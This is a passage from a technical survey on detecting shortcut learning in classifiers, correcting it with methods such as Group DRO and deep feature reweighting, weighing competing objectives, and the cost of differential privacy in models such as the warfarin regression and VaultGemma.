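| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Four classifiers did significantly worse without the companion sound, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these had learned a shortcut. Their software named three of the shortcuts clearly but the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It didn't mention a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on one. This suggests that the software was not just listing the sounds in the recordings, since such a list might have included the clock.

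Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only mentions of the companion sounds they had chosen. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the software also listed "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". The "Explosion" was probably misidentified applause, and the "Beep" may have come from snippets of music. Someone who didn't know the right answer would have had to investigate all three. The trial also included no people, so it doesn't show whether they would recognise "Continuous Sound" as a sign of trouble.

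A third approach helps locate a shortcut that people already suspect. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) audited image classifiers on five datasets, including celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They compared each classifier's attributions with those of two other models, one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the background, and one trained on balanced data to do the original task. Regions that the audited classifier shared with the attribute model, after allowing for the model trained on balanced data, counted as evidence of a shortcut. The software then grouped images with similar patterns.

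In one group of portraits, the classifier got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten most typical images, compared with about 13 per cent of portraits overall. Most of the ten showed blond men, who were rare in the training data. Achara and colleagues also used the groups' error rates to rank new images by risk. In every dataset, the riskiest fifth contained clearly more than a fifth of the errors, so an auditor starting there would find mistakes faster than by checking images at random.

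It is less certain that the method locates the shortcut itself. Achara and colleagues covered the supposed shortcut regions in Waterbirds, which should have narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. The gap widened slightly, although it narrowed in some of the other datasets. Covering part of a background may leave enough of it visible to mislead the classifier.

An auditor also needs labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the comparison model. Someone who has both may not need the explanation. For one type of network on Waterbirds, Achara and colleagues used their maps to adjust the classifier's internal activity over five rounds. This reduced the gap from about 42 points to 24. The comparison model, which they had to train anyway, had a gap of 6 points.

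### Sparse autoencoders and the demand for testable claims

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to finding unexpected shortcuts, because people don't have to guess what the shortcut is first. But the researchers in the profession experiment already knew the misleading cue, so their result is clearer evidence that people can remove shortcuts this way than that they can discover them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects several disappointing results. A 2025 study it cites found that adjusting a model's activity along the direction of a concept changes its behaviour as intended on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others. Another found that a feature linked to refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Autoencoders have helped uncover mislabelled examples and simple spurious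 features, but have often failed to help on out-of-distribution data.

Lee and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) for the claim that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. That paper's title suggests a more serious problem, that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Brzozowski and Chung found the same when they varied the random starting point. If two autoencoders find different features in the same model, one autoencoder's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. A feature that an autoencoder does find can still be a useful clue if somebody checks it.

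Lee and colleagues want every interpretation to meet three standards. It should be falsifiable, so that a test could prove it wrong; reproducible, so that it holds across repeated runs and modest changes in the data; and predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions. They rate four families of methods by judgement rather than measurement, and none clearly meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

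Their main example shows why the standards matter for shortcuts. Suppose a model that translates English into Spanish has learned from texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit inside it becomes active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The unit might detect doctors, in which case the model is using profession as a shortcut for gender, or it might detect men, as it should. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly. Distinguishing them requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another profession.

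An explanation can be underspecified in the same way as the model it describes. If snow and wolves always appear together, a feature that is active on every wolf photograph could represent either one. Explaining more photographs like these wouldn't show which.

The claim that a classifier relied on the copyright tag was good by these standards, because the researchers could have disproved it by editing pictures.

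### Explanations against changed data

All of these trials changed the data to establish which models had a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues added the signal to images, Bolaños and colleagues removed the companion sound, Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote texts, and Achara and colleagues balanced the test set. The blur allows the most direct comparison of predictions with attributions. Blurring the background changed more than 85 per cent of the spurious networks' relevant predictions, but the attributions for those networks barely reflected the blur.

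That comparison favours changed data partly because the researchers knew what to change. Someone who hadn't thought of blur wouldn't know to blur the test images. But changed data can also come from a new source, and then nobody has to guess the cue. Zech and colleagues didn't need to suspect the hospital markings to see that their pneumonia network did worse on X-rays from Indiana. Such a test can be small. If a model gets 90 per cent right in its own hospital and 70 out of 100 X-rays right in another, the margin of error on the second figure is about 9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

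This kind of test has its own weaknesses. The new data need reliable labels, which can be expensive in medicine. The new source may share the shortcut, as it would if every hospital put the same kind of tag on its X-rays. Achara and colleagues also point out, in favour of attributions, that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal its cause, whereas attributions at least suggest where in the image to look. The drop might not come from a shortcut at all, for instance if the new X-rays are of poorer quality.

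Explanations therefore seem more useful for finding what a model relies on than for certifying that it relies on nothing wrong. When data from a new source exposes a fault, an attribution or a list of concepts can narrow the search for the cause, and an edited image can confirm it. A reassuring explanation adds little for a model that passes, because faulty networks in the X-ray study could produce reassuring explanations too.

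The trials don't show how auditors can best spend their time. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same faulty model and the same number of hours, with one team using explanations and the other collecting and labelling new data. The team with explanations might still do better when new data are scarce, or when the shortcut is as easy to recognise as a copyright tag.

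## When two objectives compete

When an explanation or a test on new data exposes a shortcut, the model's developers learn which cases it gets wrong. If the shortcut is snow, they can sort their test photographs into four groups (wolves and huskies, each with and without snow) and calculate the accuracy in each. The lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy. Before they knew about the shortcut, the developers could only try to improve average accuracy. Now they can try to improve worst-group accuracy too, but a correction that raises it often lowers the average, so what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a mismatched objective has become a trade-off between two objectives.

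### Choosing between three models

Suppose the makers have trained three models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 60% |
| B | 94% | 72% |
| C | 91% | 90% |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A would dominate a model with 95 and 58 per cent, so nobody who cared only about these two figures would choose that model over A. None of A, B and C dominates another. They form the Pareto front, the set of available models for which any alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another.

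To choose from the front, the makers have to decide how much each objective matters. With a weighted sum, they pick a weight w between 0 and 1 and take the model with the highest value of

w × average accuracy + (1 − w) × worst-group accuracy

The weighted sum is 60 + 37w for A, 72 + 22w for B and 90 + w for C. B beats A only if w is below 0.80 and beats C only if w is above about 0.86, so B does not win at any weight. C wins if w is below about 0.83, and A wins above that. On a graph of the two accuracies, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through 94 and 75 per cent. A weighted sum never selects a model below such a line.

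The constraint method sets a minimum for one objective and maximises the other. If average accuracy must be at least 93 per cent, the method excludes C and selects B, which has higher worst-group accuracy than A. The result still depends on the choice of minimum, which is a judgement. A minimum of 95 per cent would select A, and a minimum of 90 per cent would select C.

Although the weighted sum passes over B, the makers could get a better compromise by picking a model at random for each photograph, using A a third of the time and C otherwise. Average accuracy would then be 93 per cent and worst-group accuracy at least 80, so this mixture meets the same minimum and beats B by at least 8 points on the worst group. However, the same photograph could get different answers on different days. If that is unacceptable, as it might be in a hospital, B is the best choice.

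### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made performance on the worst group the training objective. One of their tests was Waterbirds, a dataset they created by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training photographs, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. A classifier that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would have an average accuracy of 98.8 per cent on the training set.

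Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. In words, it makes the highest group loss as low as possible. The purpose is to protect the model against any change in how common the groups are. The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the loss on the worst group.

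The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a number that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses have more influence.

With the usual training settings, Group DRO often changed little. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any group for the method to reduce. On the task of classifying hair colour in celebrity portraits, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy in every group on the training data, but only 41.1 per cent in the worst group on the test data.

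Sagawa and colleagues therefore made it harder for the network to fit the data, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters much more than usual. With such a penalty, a network can't fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with the penalty reached an average accuracy of 95.7 per cent but only 21.3 per cent in the worst group, while Group DRO reached 96.6 and 84.6 per cent.

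The remaining errors came partly from the small groups, where test accuracy was furthest below training accuracy. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 photographs and 0.03 for the largest group, of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7.

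A simpler method, upweighting, makes each group count equally in the average loss. It did nearly as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds, but it did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often signal a contradiction. Upweighting got 81.2 per cent on average and 64.8 per cent in the worst group, compared with 82.8 and 66.4 per cent for ordinary training and 81.4 and 77.7 per cent for Group DRO.

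Choosing other weights might not have helped. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the Group DRO solution is always one of the best solutions for some set of weights. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Suppose training can reach three solutions, whose losses on two examples are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The compromise, (0.6, 0.6), has the lowest worst-case loss. But its weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights that add up to 1, while one of the other two solutions always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. So the compromise, like model B, isn't the best solution under any weighting. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample.

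### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this may be unnecessary, because a network that relies on the background may also have learned to recognise the birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested the networks on ordinary Waterbirds photographs and on the same birds against plain grey.

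| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well when there was no misleading background, but they differed in how much the background influenced their answers.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may account for some of their skill with birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in small networks trained from scratch on pairs of pictures. Each pair had a handwritten digit above a second digit, a garment or a vehicle. In some of these networks, the upper digit completely determined the network's answer, yet a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could usually still identify the lower picture. The classifier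 was less accurate for vehicles if the upper digit had perfectly predicted the correct answer in training, but it succeeded with vehicles too when 1 per cent of the training pictures broke the pattern.

Their correction, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps every layer of a trained network except the last, which turns the features into an answer. It trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This is only logistic regression on the existing features, so it takes minutes even for large datasets. The table compares DFR with the older results on Waterbirds, using 2019 figures from Sagawa and colleagues and 2022 figures from Kirichenko and colleagues.

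| Method | Year | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2019 | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 2019 | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 2019 | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training | 2022 | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| DFR | 2022 | 94.2% | 92.9% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points in the worst group, so a difference of a point or two between methods from different papers means little. Within each paper, however, the corrections raised the worst-group result by 18 to 28 points and lowered the average result by about 2 to 4 points.

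Average accuracy falls because the small groups hardly count towards it. Raising accuracy by 25 points for waterbirds on land adds only 0.3 points to the average, while losing one point on the birds with their usual background lowers it by 0.95 points.

Both methods need group labels, which record the background as well as the bird. Group DRO needs them for every training example, while DFR needs them only for the small balanced set. However, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that DFR still needs that set to perform best.

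### Correction guided by explanations

Explanation methods can also help to correct a model. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), which is based on concept vectors like those in TCAV. Suppose a classifier of smiling faces relies on a watermark. Its developers take images of one class, such as smiling faces, average a layer's activity over the images with the watermark, and subtract the average over those without it. The result is a vector, v, that points towards "watermark". They use only one class so that v doesn't include the difference between smiling and not smiling.

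The makers then train the model further with the loss

cross-entropy + λ × S²

where S is the sensitivity of the model's output to a small step along v. If S is 0.4 and λ is 10, the penalty is 1.6. Since S is squared, the penalty discourages the model from treating the watermark as evidence either for or against a smile.

This is a weighted sum of two objectives, prediction and insensitivity to the watermark, and λ sets their relative weights. *From Hope to Safety* warns that accuracy on clean images may fall, because v can overlap with concepts the model needs. P-ClArC, an older, related method, gives every image's activations the same value along v before they reach the later layers, as if no image had the watermark. It requires less computation but carries a similar risk.

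Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead adds the missing examples to the training data. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposed it as a way to use feedback from experts. It works as follows:

1. A generative model alters each image just enough for the classifier to change its answer.
2. A teacher, who may be an expert or another model, judges whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
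3. If it doesn't, the image joins the training data under its original label.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

For instance, the classifier might change its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the watermark gets bolder. The teacher sees that the mouth hasn't moved, so the method adds an unsmiling face with a bold watermark to the training data, which lacked such examples. The method can therefore work even if a group is empty, whereas Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group.

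CFKD doesn't need group labels, but without them its users can't calculate worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes using "feedback accuracy" instead, which is the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher agrees on only 60 of 200 images, the score is 0.3, and the classifier probably still relies on something irrelevant.

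### A comparison with scarce data

Earlier tests of such methods often provided plenty of examples from the small groups for tuning. Delzer and Bender's April 2026 comparison used conditions closer to those in medicine, where data are scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only 8 from each small group, and 200 validation images, with only 2 from each.

They tested five methods on nine datasets. Eight of these were two versions each of four tasks: judging the brightness of a small square, recognising smiles in portraits with a watermark, recognising blond hair, and finding tumours in tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The ninth had 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading clue to their stage of development, and nobody had adjusted this correlation for the experiment.

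Each method started from the same faulty network, and methods that need group labels were given correct ones. The table averages the results over the nine datasets. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
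| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six datasets and the second highest on two. On the ninth, a version of the tissue samples, it left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4 per cent and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue looked right.

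The ranking warrants some caution. Bender is an author of both papers that developed CFKD, and Delzer is an author of the later one. More importantly, the teacher that stood in for a human expert was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD access to knowledge that the other methods didn't have.

DFR was also at a disadvantage because Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training the new last layer on data the network hasn't seen, whereas Delzer and Bender reused training images to treat all the methods alike. In most cases the network already classified the 32 selected images perfectly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. With the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it reached 82.7 per cent average group accuracy, close to CFKD's 83.9. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that was already trained. The comparison is good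 evidence about repairing a given model with very little data, but not about how DFR and Group DRO can perform under better conditions.

Correct group labels are also rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which sorts relevance maps into groups, and got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The methods usually did worse with these labels. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below the uncorrected network's 72.5 per cent.

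Tuning was unreliable even with correct labels. If a small group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A model that classifies 30 per cent of such images correctly has a 9 per cent chance of getting both right. If someone tries 20 settings that each produce a model this poor, and the results are independent, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Models trained with different settings tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower, but it still rises with the number of settings tried.

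This mattered most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. On one version of the hair colour task, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at layer 1 of the network, but best on the test images at layer 6. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it has few settings to tune. Delzer and Bender chose between models by average group accuracy, which gives the worst group no extra weight. On the other version of the hair colour task, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.7 to 73.1 per cent while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2 to 35.8 per cent.

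### True limits and present gaps

When trained models show a trade-off between two objectives, it may be unavoidable, or a better method could eliminate it. The Pareto front alone isn't enough to tell which, because it contains only the models available so far.

In simple cases, people can calculate the limit. In the earlier example of blurred wolf and husky photographs, snow predicts the right label 95 per cent of the time and shape 85 per cent. A rule based on snow misclassifies every wolf without snow, while a rule based on shape is equally accurate in every group. The best compromises are random mixtures of these two rules, so each point of average accuracy above 85 per cent lowers worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points. If the average has to be at least 90 per cent, worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 42.5 per cent.

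No training method can get past this limit, because it applies to every rule that uses only these two cues. Sharper photographs could raise the limit by making the shape a more reliable cue. If the shape always identified the animal, a single rule would score 100 per cent on both objectives, and any trade-off between trained models would be a gap between those models and that rule.

Waterbirds is probably closer to this second situation. On grey backgrounds, the networks were right about 94 per cent of the time in the worst group, so the background was still useful as extra evidence. A network with that much skill is likely to lose some average accuracy if it ignores the background. That loss should shrink as recognition improves, since someone who knows birds and sees one clearly wouldn't need the background.

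If a new model does better on both objectives, the older one had not reached the limit. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed part of a language model, with its parameters fixed, between an image network and its classifier. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy rose from 62.6 to 65.2 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 12.5 to 20.2 per cent. Accuracy improved in all four groups, so the new model is better under any weighting of them. The overall figures aren't comparable with the older averages, which weight each group by its share of the training data. But the original network was so weak in the worst group that the improvement is little evidence of where the limit lies.

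The failure of one method is weak evidence that no other method would work. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape and less on texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34 per cent, but a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81 per cent. That network was 60.3 per cent accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.0 per cent for the original, so the experiment leaves open whether one network could both rely on shape and classify ordinary pictures well.

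Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes such questions in terms of sets of models. Let H be the set of all models a method could choose and H_C the subset that satisfies some constraint. Then

lowest loss in H_C ≥ lowest loss in H

because the best model in a subset can't be better than the best in the whole set. It may be just as good, though. Many models often predict about equally well, and if one of them also satisfies the constraint, the constraint costs almost nothing.

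In the example with three models, suppose the makers accept any average within 3 points of the best, which leaves A and B. They can then also require 70 per cent in the worst group without accepting a lower average, because B satisfies both conditions. If they require 80 per cent, only C qualifies, and they lose 6 points of average accuracy. But this loss is calculated from only three models. For neural networks, nobody can check every model in H, so a search that finds no good model in H_C doesn't prove that there is none.

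Without a proof, researchers could fix a minimum for average accuracy and see how high worst-group accuracy gets as they add examples from the small groups, enlarge the network and try different methods. If it keeps rising, the trade-off was at least partly a gap. If very different methods all level off at a similar accuracy, a limit becomes more plausible, especially if experts who see the same images make the same mistakes. The methods should all have the same information. CFKD's lead in the 2026 comparison shows that a knowledgeable teacher helps, but not that CFKD gets more out of the same data.

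Errors in the test labels can also look like a limit. On the hair colour task, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, while average accuracy fell from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent. Delzer and Bender note that the labels in this collection of portraits are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong, so even a classifier that recognised every hair colour would be marked wrong on some portraits. To estimate how much label errors affect the scores, several people could independently relabel the portraits that the best models get wrong.

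## Privacy against prediction quality

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main example of two competing objectives is privacy and prediction quality. Several studies have measured how much protecting privacy reduces prediction quality. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of what a model has learned, depending on the number of records, the training method and the definition of privacy.

### The guarantee

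A trained model can give away information about the people in its training data. For example, a language model may repeat somebody's phone number. Differential privacy limits this risk by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training algorithm, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

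Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose an observer knows every record except one, and thinks two versions of that record are equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the output can multiply the odds of one version against the other by at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest probability the observer can reach, starting from 50% |
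|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Most private training methods satisfy a slightly weaker version, which adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

### A private average

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average of n values between 0 and 1, such as the share of its patients who have a certain disease. Changing one patient's value moves the average by at most 1/n. To hide a change of that size, the hospital can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to

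exp(−nε × |noise|)

If the average shifts by 1/n, the probability density at any published figure changes by a factor of at most exp(nε × 1/n) = e^ε, as the definition of ε-differential privacy requires.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2/(nε). The average also has a sampling error, because the n patients are only a sample of the people the hospital might want to know about. The standard deviation of the sampling error is at most 0.5/√n. The table compares the two standard deviations for ε = 0.1.

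| Patients | Privacy noise | Sampling error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.005 |

With 100 patients, the noise added for privacy makes the estimate too inaccurate to be useful, since a true share of 0.30 could easily come out as 0.16 or 0.44. With 10,000 patients, the noise increases the overall error by only about 4 per cent. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so even strong privacy adds little to the error when the dataset is large enough.

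### How DP-SGD trains a model

Training a model takes many averages rather than one. At each step of gradient descent, the algorithm averages the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter) over a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) makes each of these averages private:

1. Choose a batch at random, giving every training example the same small chance of being in it.
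2. Calculate a separate gradient, g, for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). No single example can now move the sum by more than C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Move the parameters according to this noisy average.
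6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

The simplest accounting method adds up the ε of every step, but 100,000 steps at 0.01 each would total 1,000. Modern methods give much lower totals because they use the fact that each example is in few batches and that the noise is independent at each step. In practice, developers choose the number of steps and the privacy budget first, then calculate how much noise they need.

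Clipping can reduce accuracy because it reduces the influence of unusual examples the most. Suppose nine examples in a batch have a gradient of −0.2 for some parameter and a tenth, rare example has a gradient of 5. The average is 0.32. With a clipping limit of C = 1, the tenth gradient becomes 1 and the average becomes −0.08, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

The noise affects every parameter, so its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, the noise in the sum is about 19,000 times C. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise in the average is about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. In a batch of 518,000, it is less than 4 per cent as long. Larger batches therefore greatly reduce the noise relative to the gradient, but they require more computing power and use up the privacy budget faster,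 because each example is used more often.

### The warfarin study

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves them at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a linear regression model that predicts the dose from facts such as age, height and weight, and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers often publish such models while keeping the patients' records secret.

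They asked whether somebody with the model could work out a patient's genes. In what they call a model inversion attack, the attacker knows the patient's actual dose and some background facts, tries each possible gene variant in the model, and chooses the one with the highest value of

how common the variant is × how likely the actual dose is, given the model's prediction

If other facts are unknown too, the attacker adds up this product over their possible values. Suppose the patient takes 3 mg a day, and the model predicts 6, 4.5 and 3 mg for three equally common variants of VKORC1, with a typical error of 1.5 mg. The third variant then has a probability of 57 per cent, against 35 and 8 per cent for the others. (These figures are invented.)

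On the real data, the attack identified a patient's VKORC1 variant up to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, it was no more accurate than guessing. Its accuracy on VKORC1 was about 3 percentage points higher for the 2,644 patients in the training data than for 853 others, so most of its success did not depend on whether the patient's record had been used in training.

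Fredrikson and colleagues then trained private versions of the model, mainly with the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the objective before minimising it. With ε at or below 1, the attack did little better than guessing and no better on the training patients than on others. With ε at 5 or more, it again did better on the training patients than on others.

The researchers simulated a clinical trial to find out how this protection would affect patients. Each simulated patient got a starting dose from the ordinary model, a private model or standard practice, which starts everyone at 10 mg a day. Over 90 days, a physiological model estimated how the patient's blood responded, and the simulated clinic adjusted the dose at regular visits. Private models with ε at 5 or below increased the risk of stroke, bleeding and death compared with standard practice, in the worst case to 1.26 times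 the risk. Private models seemed to reduce some risks only with ε at 20 or above, and at those values they offered little privacy.

The standard practice of giving a fixed dose uses no patient records, so it reveals nothing about patients. At every privacy budget that protected patients' genetic data, a hospital would have done better on both privacy and prediction quality by giving the fixed dose than by using a model.

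### A better mechanism and a more successful attack

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, tested a simpler method, output perturbation, on the same data. It trains the model normally and then adds noise to the finished weights. As with the private average, the noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of changing one record. Wu and colleagues reduced that effect by penalizing large weights. With a stronger penalty, the weights need less noise but fit the data less well.

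They report accurate models even at ε = 0.1, whereas the functional mechanism needed an ε of about 5 to produce comparable ones. In the same kind of simulated trial, when ε was small, their models also led to a much lower risk of stroke, bleeding and death than the functional mechanism did. Much of the harm in the first study therefore seems to have come from the mechanism rather than from differential privacy itself.

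But the attack became more successful too. At ε = 0.2, the mean squared error fell from 22.57 with the functional mechanism to 1.82 with output perturbation, while the attack's accuracy on VKORC1 rose from 35 to 45 per cent. These figures are for a version that used the training data to choose its settings, which isn't strictly private, but a version that didn't came close on both measures. Giving a private method more training data had a similar effect.

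Wu and colleagues explain that differential privacy is a property of the training process, while the attack uses the trained model. An accurate model captures the link between VKORC1 and the dose, and anyone who knows that link can use it to guess a patient's variant from the dose, even if that patient's records were never used in training. In the first study, small privacy budgets seem to have protected the gene mainly by making the model too inaccurate to reveal the link. At ε = 0.2, the attack on the functional mechanism did no better than guessing, but the model was also of little use to doctors.

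Wu and colleagues leave open whether the attack counts as a breach of privacy. They write that people who care only about differential privacy can ignore it, but that some medical professionals worry about it. If it isn't a breach, the trade-off is between differential privacy and accuracy, and it shrinks with more data and better mechanisms. If it is, the trade-off is between accuracy and keeping the gene secret, and it can't be eliminated as long as the attacker knows the dose, because the gene affects the dose. For such cases, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting who can use the model.

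### A language model trained privately from the start

Until recently, most differentially private language models were ordinary models with some private training added at the end. This does not protect the text used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained privately throughout, on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) as the earlier Gemma 2. The model has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in ten billion. When released, it was the largest openly available language model with such a guarantee.

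The batch of 518,000 examples mentioned above is VaultGemma's. To plan the training, the team derived scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the number of steps and, for private training, the ratio of noise to batch size. They trained small models in many configurations. For each configuration, they tried seven learning rates (step sizes) and fitted a parabola to estimate the best one. They also trained for five different numbers of steps, T, and fitted the curve

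loss = E + A / T^α

to the results, where E, A and α are constants. The final model's loss was within 1 per cent of the prediction. Accurate predictions matter because a wrong choice could waste the whole training run, which took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. ARC-Easy tests school science, HellaSwag tests the ability to predict how a described scene continues, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

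| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as those trained without privacy protections roughly five years ago. But VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and different training recipe rather than from privacy.

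To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it continued each with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent changed. They found no memorised passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had reproduced some.

### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, often on a company's or hospital's own records. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 examples with and without DP-SGD. The table shows the models' accuracy on MultiNLI, where guessing is right about a third of the time.

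| Model | Not private | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 80.6% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

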